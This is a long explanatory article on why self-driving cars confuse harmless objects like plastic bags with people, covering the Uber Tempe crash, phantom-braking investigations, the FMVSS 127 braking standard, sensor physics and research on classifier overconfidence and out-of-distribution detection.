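The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It did not name the software as the probable cause.

It listed three shortcomings at Uber's self-driving division as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to the division's inadequate safety culture. Two other factors contributed to the crash: Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

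The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

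Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody was next to the operator to notice the phone. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Efrati later reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that a manager had warned the division's top executives about the danger of the software five days before the crash.

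In separate findings, the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk that the software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path, and for its rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. But the investigators expected a test system to make mistakes, and they focused on whether Uber had safeguards to catch them. Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who was not looking at the road.

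### What other software might have done

The Volvo had factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the company's own software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Templeton describes switching off a car's built-in system as fairly common among developers, who expect their own to be better.

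Volvo simulated how the disabled system would have responded in 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing, with different walking speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even when the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

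Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed its pedestrian and cyclist detection was designed for, 43 mph. Volvo's findings do have some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

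According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software in a simulation using the sensor data from the crash. The new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

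This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to save her and the older software failed to use it. The test is weaker evidence of how the new software would handle other people. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, and the new version also contained changes unrelated to those described here.

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed each of the rules that had failed in Tempe. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it, and the car would brake hard even if braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on as a backup. Each car again carried two people.

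Uber told investigators that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, which leaves a car much more time before it must brake. So the result is weak evidence of how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

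## What goes wrong when cars brake for harmless objects?

Uber held back its test car's brakes because it feared that needless stops would cause crashes. In April 2024, two motorcyclists rear-ended test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, within four days of each other. Zoox concluded both times that its software had braked harder than necessary. The crashes led to a federal investigation and a recall.

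### Zoox's recall

Zoox's *Chronology*, the company's own account, describes both crashes. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a Zoox car braked hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between the lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision, apparently with the motorcycle, and the car braked in front of the motorcycle. Both cars had a safety driver on board.

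The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation that May and examined data on the hard stops that Zoox's software had commanded. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's cars contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries.

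Zoox filed a recall for 258 driving systems in March 2025, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), but it had already updated the software in all of them by November 2024. The company had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild, and it said it was filing "in light of NHTSA's position". It also told the regulator that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024.

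Better classification would probably not have prevented either crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1*, a letter to Zoox, states that both cars were braking in response to another road user, so the software had detected something real. The cars braked hard for someone they were not about to hit, which is a different kind of false alarm from stopping for a bag.

### Injured test drivers

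Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car. On 27 August 2026, the technology site TechCrunch reported on injuries to test drivers, using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 such injuries in 2024 and 2025.

| Employer | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
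|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driving contractors | 5 (by subtraction) | 11 | 16 |
| Zoox | – | – | Up to 8 |

The figures for both years come from Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026). The 11 come from BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which attributes them to Transdev, a company that employs testers for Waymo. The 5 is correct only if both articles counted the same group of workers. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because 16 plus "up to" 8 is at most 24, but Richman gives 24 as the minimum.

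The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and braking did not cause all of them. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* also mentions quick changes of direction, and some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots. In one case a Waymo reversed unexpectedly, and the spinning steering wheel caught the test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

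Some of the hard stops had a good reason. One Waymo braked for children in its path, and its test driver needed 175 days off work. BGR also describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking. (If this is the same incident, the two accounts differ on its cause.) In at least two more Waymo cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. BGR suggests that the software may have perceived an obstacle that wasn't there. That is possible, but a fault in the brakes or the planner could look the same to the driver.

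The reports most similar to braking for a plastic bag come from Zoox's test drivers, who described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. According to Richman, they told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed. This does not contradict what Zoox told NHTSA, which concerned only the two situations in the recall. One Zoox employee also described the car braking abruptly because the whole system had shut down. A better classifier would not help in that case, because the software has not mistaken anything for a hazard.

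Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries to its workers seriously, hard braking is sometimes necessary, and the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles it had driven in testing. Both companies make a fair point about scale, but we can't reliably calculate an injury rate from their mileage because the miles and the injuries may cover different years.

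Workplace records also leave out paying passengers, who are not employees. Passengers may have a smoother ride than test drivers, who often work with unfinished software. But a passenger may be leaning forward to pick up a bag when the car brakes, while a test driver is belted and watching the road.

### Tesla's phantom braking

NHTSA's largest collection of complaints about needless braking concerns Tesla's driver-assistance features, which control the car while a human supervises. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022), after 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The document closing the investigation gives 314 complaints for the same date. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the number at 758.

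When NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had 1,182 complaints of its own and another 25,731 reports from Tesla. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900 reports for the 695,000 cars covered. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If those cars account for all the reports, each had about seven on average, which would fit the early complaints that the braking often happened repeatedly in one drive.

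In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests that shadows may have played a part, because a shadow can look like an object in a camera image but does not reflect radar. However, NHTSA did not conclude that shadows were the cause.

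The cars slowed without stopping, which helps explain why the regulator found no crashes. If a driver behind copies the slowdown 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the two cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of 29 metres, and a 15 mph slowdown would shrink it by 10 metres. A full stop would take 44 metres, so the second car would hit the first.

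The Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless robotaxi has nobody to do this, so the absence of crashes in the Teslas is weak evidence of what the same fault would do in a robotaxi.

NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. In some of those cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane.

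NHTSA closed the Tesla case without requiring anything of the company, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this did not mean it had ruled out a defect. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and the number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints rose whenever the problem was in the news, so part of the fall may only mean that owners had stopped reporting it.

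### Which of these were false alarms?

The cases differ a good deal in how firmly anyone has established that the car braked for something harmless.

| Case | What the car braked for | False alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox crashes, April 2024 | Real road users it was not about to hit | Yes, by Zoox's own account |
| Zoox test drivers' complaints | Debris that the drivers say did not exist | Probably, but this rests on their word |
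| Tesla complaints | Nothing the drivers could see | Probably in most cases; exact cause unknown |
| Waymo injuries with no clear reason | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo test driver off work for 175 days | Children in the car's path | No |
| Zoox system shutdowns | No object; the system had failed | No |

All the confirmed false alarms in the table involve real road users, and no case is known to involve a plastic bag. There is good evidence that false alarms hurt people, but it does not show that bags are a common cause.

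### Planners that stop for boxes beside the road

A car can also stop for a harmless object that it has perceived correctly. Ziwen Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, demonstrated this in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a study of how an attacker might use ordinary objects to stop a self-driving car.

A tool called PlanFuzz tests the planner on its own. It gives the planner a description of a scene and the objects in it, so camera and lidar errors can't affect the result. It places the objects only where they should give the car no reason to stop, such as beside the lane with plenty of room to pass. Then it keeps changing the scene, choosing what to try next based on how close the planner came to stopping.

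The researchers applied the tool to three planners from Autoware and Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They found nine previously unknown flaws. Roadside cardboard boxes and bicycles made cars stop permanently on empty roads and at junctions. In another test, a car gave up a lane change because of a nonexistent threat.

Over-cautious rules caused the braking in these cases. For example, a planner that requires more clearance than the car needs will treat a box on the verge as if it blocked the road. Identifying the box with complete certainty makes no difference if the rule applies to any object in that position. Developers can relax such a rule, but they must then make sure the car still stops for a child standing in the same place.

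PlanFuzz searches for the arrangements most likely to cause trouble, so the nine flaws show that such stops can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do. The planners it tested were open-source versions from 2022 or earlier. Waymo and Tesla use different software, and a learned planner may have no explicit clearance rule to relax, although it could learn the same behavior in training.

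### Pressure to brake less

A developer whose cars brake needlessly will hear about it from injured staff, annoyed owners and the regulator. The easiest response is to raise the threshold for braking, but then the cars will also fail to brake for pedestrians more often. These failures are much rarer than needless stops, so a small fleet could drive for a long time before anyone noticed the increase.

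In its two closing documents, NHTSA accepted Zoox's data as evidence that the update had resolved the hard braking, and recorded the fall in incidents at Tesla. It did not report checking whether either company's updated software had become slower to brake for real hazards. Both companies may have fixed their false alarms through better perception or prediction, without causing this delay. But raising the threshold for braking would also reduce needless stops, so counting those stops can't show which change the companies made.

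### A standard that tests both errors

In May 2024, NHTSA created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a standard for new light vehicles that a car can fail either by not braking when it should or by braking when it shouldn't. A car therefore can't pass by braking for everything or for nothing. The standard covers automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. AEB is much simpler than an automated driving system (ADS), but it also has to decide whether to brake.

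In the pedestrian tests, the car drives towards an adult or child dummy on a track. The dummy may cross from either side, emerge from behind parked cars, stand in the lane or walk along it. The highest test speed is between 50 and 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, and testers repeat several scenarios in the dark. To pass, the car must not touch the dummy. The standard also requires the system to work outside these scenarios. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* gives the required speed range as 6.2 to 45.3 mph for pedestrians and up to 90 mph for vehicles.

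Two further tests, both at 80 km/h, check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars about 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its emergency braking adds more than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. This limit is slightly above the mild braking a car might use as a precaution while it rechecks an object, so a car can brake that gently and still pass.

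Neither test uses a light, drifting object. The plate and the parked cars do not move, and every moving object in the standard's tests represents a person or a vehicle that the car must brake for. A system could therefore pass even if it braked hard for every windblown bag, or if it ignored anything that did not look like a dummy or a car, including some real people.

Two tests are also too few to estimate how often false alarms happen. Suppose a car brakes needlessly for one harmless object in a hundred, and the plate and the parked cars are typical of such objects. The car would pass one run of each test 98% of the time. When NHTSA proposed the two tests in 2023, it described them as a minimum and expected manufacturers to do much more checking of their own.

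The standard is in force, but manufacturers do not have to comply yet, and most have until 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until 2032. Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the existing dates stand unless the agency adopts the change. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

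NHTSA's main reason for the delay is misses. In preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Carmakers have objected to the standard mainly because of false alarms. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged it in court in January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case that February while the government reviewed the rule. The group's president, John Bozzella, says that without substantial changes the standard will make cars with AEB unpredictable and erratic to drive, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story.

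He could be right that there would be more needless stops. To avoid contact at a higher speed, a system has to decide to brake while the object is further away and the driver may still be about to steer round it, and some of those early decisions will be wrong. But he gave no estimate in his statement of how many needless stops this would cause. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, so the extra false alarms would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh those benefits. The agency has now asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking, which might make that comparison possible.

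## Why is the difference hard for learned perception?

A plastic bag is safe to drive through mainly because it weighs a few grams. No sensor on a car measures weight, so the software has to infer it from an object's shape, surface and movement. *Autonomous driving challenge* (Fathollahi and Kasturi, 2016) gives the example of two boxes that look alike in an image, one empty and the other full of metal, and adds that a classifier could mistake a bouncing plastic container for a gas cylinder.

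### What each sensor receives

On an unlit street, a camera relies almost entirely on light from the car's headlights. A pale bag and a pale coat reflect similar amounts of that light, and from far away both may appear as small bright patches with little texture. A bag also has no fixed outline for a classifier to learn. AEye's *False Positive*, a web page about a balloon in a car's path, claims that a camera system depends entirely on training with every form a soft object can take. AEye sells lidar, so it has an interest in making cameras look weak, but the problem it describes is real.

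Lidar and radar work in the dark, but few lidar points come back from a distant object. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically. At 40 metres the beams are 14 cm apart, and a standing person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 44 points. At 100 metres the same person returns about 7, and at 200 metres about 2. Someone crouching returns perhaps 4 points at 100 metres, and so might a large rubbish bag. Finer beam spacing gives more points at every distance, but the number still falls with the square of the distance.

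So few points show little beyond an object's rough height and width. *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports a test of one research car in which 36% of the person-sized objects detected by the lidar software were not people. Most of these were signs, fence posts and telephone poles. Lidar has improved a good deal since then, but rough height and width are still not enough to tell a person from a post of similar size.

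Radio waves pass through thin plastic almost unchanged. Carmakers rely on this when they mount radar behind bumpers and badges, although the trade magazine Microwave Journal warns that a badge often reduces the radar's range and accuracy. A carrier bag is far thinner than either. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the waves are 3.9 mm long, and the bag's film might be 0.02 mm thick. The standard formula for thin films then gives a reflection of roughly 0.04% of the power that reaches it. Skin reflects a much larger share, because it contains so much water. (So would a wet bag, or one with drink cans inside.)

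Few researchers have published radar measurements of road debris. Yamada, Shibao and Kajiwara (2021), in *Radar cross section measurement of road debris in 79 GHz-band*, measured 11 kinds and knew of no earlier report. *Radar cross-section* is the strength of an object's echo, expressed as an area. Radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of that area, so an object with a sixteenth of the cross-section is detectable at only half the distance. Rutz, Rasshofer and Biebl (2024), in *Radar Cross Section Analysis for Road Debris in Automotive FMCW Radar*, still wrote that little was known about how debris behaves in modern car radar.

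Objects that are safe to run over can also return a strong radar echo. For *DeepHybrid* (2022), researchers drove a car with a front radar towards parked cars, moving dummies and small metal objects that it could safely run over. Some of the metal objects were corner reflectors, which are designed to return a strong echo.

A walking person's arms and legs offer radar a better clue. They swing at different speeds from the body, which produces a distinctive pattern in the echo, as *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019) describes. But radar measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object, so this pattern, called *micro-Doppler*, is weakest when the person is crossing in front of the car. Someone crossing the road at 1.4 m/s, 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side, adds only about 0.1 m/s to the closing speed. *DeepHybrid*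 reports that sideways movement also made its test dummies harder to classify.

| Sensor | Drifting bag | Person | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and texture; outline keeps changing | Head and limbs, if clothing and posture show them | Little beyond the headlights |
| Lidar | Position and rough size, from a few points | The same, usually from more points | Much as by day |
| Radar | Almost no echo if dry and empty | Weak echo, with micro-Doppler if walking towards or away from the car | Much as by day |

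### Which sensors work well together

Lidar and radar together should separate a dry, empty bag from a person quite well, because both objects reflect laser light but only the person returns much of a radar echo. *Solid object detection system using laser and radar sensor fusion* (Zhu, 2015), a Google patent, describes a rule of this kind. The car points its radar at a feature that the lidar has found. If no echo comes back from that position, the software treats the feature as not solid and leaves it off the map of obstacles. The patent is about exhaust plumes and water vapour and does not discuss bags, but the same rule could also classify a thin bag as not solid.

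Such a rule is dangerous because people also have weak radar echoes. According to Microwave Journal, a radar behind a poor cover will probably fail to detect pedestrians. Suppose radar gets no echo from 95% of bags and 2% of people, and the camera and lidar data give a 40% chance that our pale shape is a person. If no echo comes back, the chance falls to 1.4%, which is still 14 times the 0.1% braking threshold from the earlier example. The car should brake, but the patent's rule would have removed the shape from the map.

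Cameras are better than lidar at identifying objects but worse at locating them. Lidar can show that a stop sign detected by the camera is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). It should also be able to show that an apparent pedestrian is a picture on a bus. Lidar helps less with a plastic bag, because the bag is a real object in the road and may be the size of a child.

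Paired sensors can also fail together. Bad weather degrades both cameras and lidar, and a dark coat may reflect little light to either. Radar is less affected, but its resolution is coarse, so it can merge a person with something nearby. *RODNet* (2021), a network that detects objects from radar alone, missed pedestrians who were next to each other. It also missed a car with its boot open and reported objects where there were only traffic signs. A person in dark clothing standing against a parked van on a wet night could be hard for all three sensors to detect.

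### Movement reveals weight, but slowly

A car's best evidence of an object's weight is how it moves. A gust of 5 m/s pushes on an open bag with a force of about 1.5 newtons, which brings a 5-gram bag up to wind speed almost at once. The same gust would accelerate a 70 kg person by only about 0.15 m/s². A shape that suddenly doubles its speed or shoots upwards is almost certainly not a person.

Fathollahi and Kasturi tried to exploit this in software. They simulated light objects that bounce and heavy ones that slide, all of the same shape, and trained a network to tell them apart from their paths alone. It was right 81% of the time using all three dimensions and 78% using height alone. They then filmed a golf ball and a wooden cube, 20 throws each, and the network did better, but these objects are extreme examples and the test was very small. The work also covers only objects that hit the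 ground, which a windblown bag may not do.

It takes time to measure such movement. Suppose the software scans ten times a second and locates the shape to within about 10 cm each time, which is optimistic for something that keeps changing its outline. After two scans, the error in its sideways speed is around 1.4 m/s, as large as walking pace. After a full second it is about 0.1 m/s, if the errors are independent. The car in the opening scene has only 1.2 seconds before it must brake, so this measurement would take most of that time. And if the wind is steady during that second, the bag drifts at walking pace and the measurement can't distinguish it from a pedestrian.

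Waymo's engineers describe a similar conflict in slides from an imaging-sensor conference. They list "multiple seconds of context often needed" among the difficulties of driving, but also say that the car typically has to make decisions at least ten times a second.

### How an unfamiliar shape gets a confident label

A *closed-set classifier* is a model that must choose among the categories it learned in training. It usually computes a raw score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities therefore always add up to one, whatever is in front of the camera.

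In the invented example below, a four-category classifier processes an ordinary bag and then a person crouching in a poncho, who looks unlike anything in its training data.

| Category | Raw score for the bag | Raw score for the person | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 12 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Pedestrian | 5 | −6 | 0.09% |
| Cyclist | 3 | −8 | 0.01% |
| Vehicle | 2 | −9 | 0.005% |

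The raw scores for the person are all much lower, because the image doesn't match any category well. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and those are the same in both columns, so the classifier assigns a 99.9% probability to the person being a bag. The probability of a pedestrian is just under the 0.1% threshold, so the car doesn't brake.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that networks that label every pixel of a road scene show this tendency, assigning unexpected objects to one of the classes they know. The usual remedy is to flag any pixel where the network's confidence falls below a threshold, but this would miss the person in our table. A threshold on the raw scores would catch that person, but unfamiliar objects don't necessarily get low raw scores.

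Developers could also add a category for unknown objects, as Autoware and Uber did. But the network has to learn that category from examples, such as traffic cones and fallen branches, and a person in a poncho may look no more like those than like the objects in other categories. Some detectors give each category a separate score instead of using softmax, so an unfamiliar object can score low on all of them. The software may then treat the object as background and not report it, even if it is a person.

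A mistake by one classifier can carry over to the next. In 2016 Waymo applied for a patent on software that decides whether a car can drive over an object. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), the published application, states that such systems have difficulty distinguishing plastic bags, paper and leaves from bricks and concrete, so autonomous vehicles often stop abruptly or swerve. In the proposed design, the software first removes all vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from its list of objects. A classifier then rates each remaining object in the car's path as drivable or not, and the software compares the classifier's confidence to a threshold. If the software fails to recognise a person in the first step, it passes that person to a classifier trained on debris.

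The application includes some protection against this. In one version, the software never sends the classifier an object above a set height, and the inventors mention bumper height as a size that no car would want to drive over. A waist-high person would be safe from the classifier under that rule, but the car would also stop for a waist-high bag. (A patent application shows what Waymo's engineers were considering in 2016, not necessarily what its cars do.)

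### Why rare cases count for little in training

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all examples. Suppose a million training images include 100 of people in ponchos. The network gives the right answer a probability of 99% on ordinary images and 0.09% on the poncho images. Log loss penalises each poncho image about 700 times as heavily as an ordinary one. But there are about 10,000 ordinary images for every poncho image, so the poncho images make up only about 6.5% of the total penalty, and training will mostly continue to improve the network's predictions on ordinary images.

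Developers can correct for this by showing the network its rare images more often. That only helps with kinds of people whose images they have already collected and labelled. Even then, if 100 images show only three different ponchos, the network may memorise those three ponchos.

The labels may be wrong. *Computer vision is badly defined*, a blog post by apperceptive, explains that supervised learning comes with strong guarantees if the training set is large enough and the labels are correct. Apperceptive, who used to work on software for autonomous cars at Perceptive Automata, says that in practice perhaps 10% of labels may be wrong. The post considers this problem tractable, and for most purposes it is, but a network's probabilities can only reflect how often annotators chose the label "person". If they mark even one crouching person in a hundred as debris, the labels are not precise enough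 to support a braking threshold of 0.1%.

The post presents questions with no single right answer as the greater concern, because people disagree about much of what they see on a road. For example, there is a right answer to whether a shape is a person, but not to whether that person is about to step back, at the moment when the car has to predict it.

### People who resemble objects, and the reverse

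The hardest people for a car to recognise are both rare in training data and physically difficult for its sensors:

- Someone *crouching or stooping* is about as tall as a full rubbish bag and returns fewer lidar points than someone standing.
- Someone *lying in the road* is lower still, and their lidar points may be hard to separate from the asphalt.
- A *poncho or blanket* hides the limbs from the camera and flaps like plastic. Radar may do better here, since it passes through thin, dry fabric to the body.
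- Someone *carrying large bags* in front of them may show the camera mostly bag.
- Someone *pushing a bicycle* presents parts of two categories, and the label may switch between them, as it did at Tempe.

Software also loses a person's posture when it reduces them to a box. Waymo (2022) points out that a box does not show whether someone is standing or sitting, and says its software also estimates *key points*, the positions of parts of the body. Key points can show the direction of the head, which often indicates where a person plans to go. They also help the software learn unusual patterns of movement, such as propelling a wheelchair. But key points are hardest to find on the people in this list, because their joints are folded up or covered.

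An upright rubbish bag has the size and rounded outline of a crouching person, and a wheelie bin has roughly the height and width of a child or a short adult. A loose tarpaulin moves, and its folds can look like limbs.

### Bins that Apollo took for pedestrians

Researchers at Singapore Management University tested how driving software responds to ordinary roadside objects, including bins and a rubbish bag (Sun, Wang and colleagues, *Natural Adversaries*, 2024). Their tool, TrashFuzz, rearranges objects beside a simulated road until a car running Baidu's Apollo 7.0 breaks a traffic law. The researchers did not paint or reshape the objects, and every arrangement had to obey 12 placement rules taken from Singapore's public guidelines and the advice of waste companies. For instance, bins must stand at least half a metre apart and not block the road.

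TrashFuzz starts with a random arrangement of objects and changes one object at a time. After each simulated drive, it calculates how close the car came to breaking each law, then continues from the change that made the most difference. It led Apollo to break 15 of the 24 laws the researchers could test. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move off, but in one case the bins appeared to overload the perception software, which then reported a red traffic light as green.

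Apollo ignored the rubbish bag, trees, a hydrant and a shopping cart, but it never ignored a bin. It labelled the small bins as vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians at different times, and the car might then wait for a bin labelled as a pedestrian to cross. It also mistook two bins close together for a single object, such as a vehicle. These errors lasted for several frames, so waiting for another frame would not have removed them.

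The researchers also tested Autoware by placing objects at random beside a simulated road, without running the full search. Its perception software labelled a bin as a pedestrian. It sometimes labelled a mailbox and a pine tree as pedestrians too, and at other times ignored them.

As with PlanFuzz, these results don't show how often such mistakes happen or how Waymo's or Tesla's software would behave. The researchers identified 82 specific ways to break the laws. Even with no added objects, Apollo broke them in 7 of these ways on average. This rose to about 13 with one object and about 20 with seven.

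The simulation has other limits. The objects came from a library of video game models, and a simulated lidar may not reproduce how real plastic reflects a laser. The researchers chose Apollo 7.0 because it was the latest version that ran stably with their simulator. They repeated each problem at least three times, but they could not fully rule out delays caused by the computers.

The test provides good evidence that objects can be mistaken for people, but almost none about the reverse. The main gap is that every object stood still beside the road, where ignoring a rubbish bag is correct. The test doesn't show whether Apollo would ignore the same bag in its lane, or a person crouching there who looked like one.

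### Would more data or larger models solve it?

Many developers would reply that all this describes small networks with short lists of categories, and that more data, larger models and general knowledge from the internet will handle the rare cases. They are at least partly right.

More data does help. A large fleet encounters thousands of windblown bags, and the Waymo application describes an easy way to label them, in which the software records whether the car, or another car it can detect, drove over the object. This method can't supply examples of people who look like bags, because drivers go round them.

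*AD4AD* (2026) argues that the possible hazards on a road are virtually unbounded, so no training set can include them all. The Good–Turing estimate gives the rough chance that the next object a fleet meets will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds the fleet has met exactly once, divided by the total number of objects it has met. If a fleet has recorded a million unusual objects and 2,000 of them were the only one of their kind, about one in 500 of the next ones will be of a new kind. More driving should lower that figure, though probably more and more slowly.

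However, a network doesn't need to have seen every kind of object. One that has learned what people look like in thousands of coats may well recognise someone in a poncho, and larger models tend to be better at this sort of generalisation. End-to-end training might also help, because it doesn't force the network to choose from a fixed list of labels. Apperceptive calls this approach promising but expects it to run into trouble, since it is hard to be confident that the car has the information it needs if nobody has worked out what to ask. End-to-end training also still learns from average performance, so rare cases count for little.

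Several recent papers try to make the software recognise when an object is unfamiliar, which is called *out-of-distribution* detection. *AD4AD* compares eight methods from fields such as factory inspection and medical imaging on AnoVox, a collection of unusual road scenes. These methods need no list of hazards. Each model trains only on normal scenes and then marks the pixels that deviate from them. Streets change more from day to day than production lines do, so a method of this kind may flag a harmless puddle or an odd shadow as readily as it flags a person.

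Vision-language models offer a way to be more selective. Many of these papers build on CLIP, which learned from a huge number of captioned images to place pictures and phrases in a shared mathematical space. A picture of a poncho should then lie near the word "poncho", even if no driving data set contains one. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* compares each part of the image with the known categories in this space, both during training and on the road. A part unlike all of them probably shows something unknown. According to the paper, this reduces false alarms on ordinary road surface and vegetation and picks out real anomalies, such as animals, more precisely.

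In *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, Song and Lee (2025) make up for missing examples by training the model with text descriptions of unfamiliar things, some close in meaning to the known categories and some distant. The model can then learn roughly where the known categories end without a photograph of every odd object. The close descriptions matter most here, because a person under a blanket is only slightly different from a pedestrian.

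*ALOOD* (2026) applies the idea to lidar, which makes it more useful at night. It matches features from the laser points with CLIP's representations of words, without needing camera images. But if an object returns only four points, there is little to match.

All these methods directly target confident wrong labels, and in our example they might stop the classifier from calling the person a bag. But the car still needs a way to decide whether to brake. An unfamiliar object could be a crouching person or a torn tarpaulin, and a car that stops for everything unfamiliar will miss fewer people but brake for more harmless objects.

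Naming the object would settle that. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines a detector that can search for objects described in words with a language model that judges whether the scene is unusual. The system was tested on real cases that had troubled automated cars, including a large panel printed with a realistic picture of the road ahead. General knowledge helps here because such panels are absent from most driving data but easy to describe. However, a model that compares an image with a short list of phrases can still repeat the old mistake. If the list contains only "pedestrian" and "plastic bag" and softmax converts the match scores into probabilities, the probabilities will again add up to one, even if the object is neither.

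Waymo considers large models too slow for real-time control, but developers can use one beforehand to find and label unusual examples of people in a fleet's recordings, then train the fast network on those examples. This is probably the best version of the reply, because it adds to the training data rare cases that the fleet recorded but nobody noticed.

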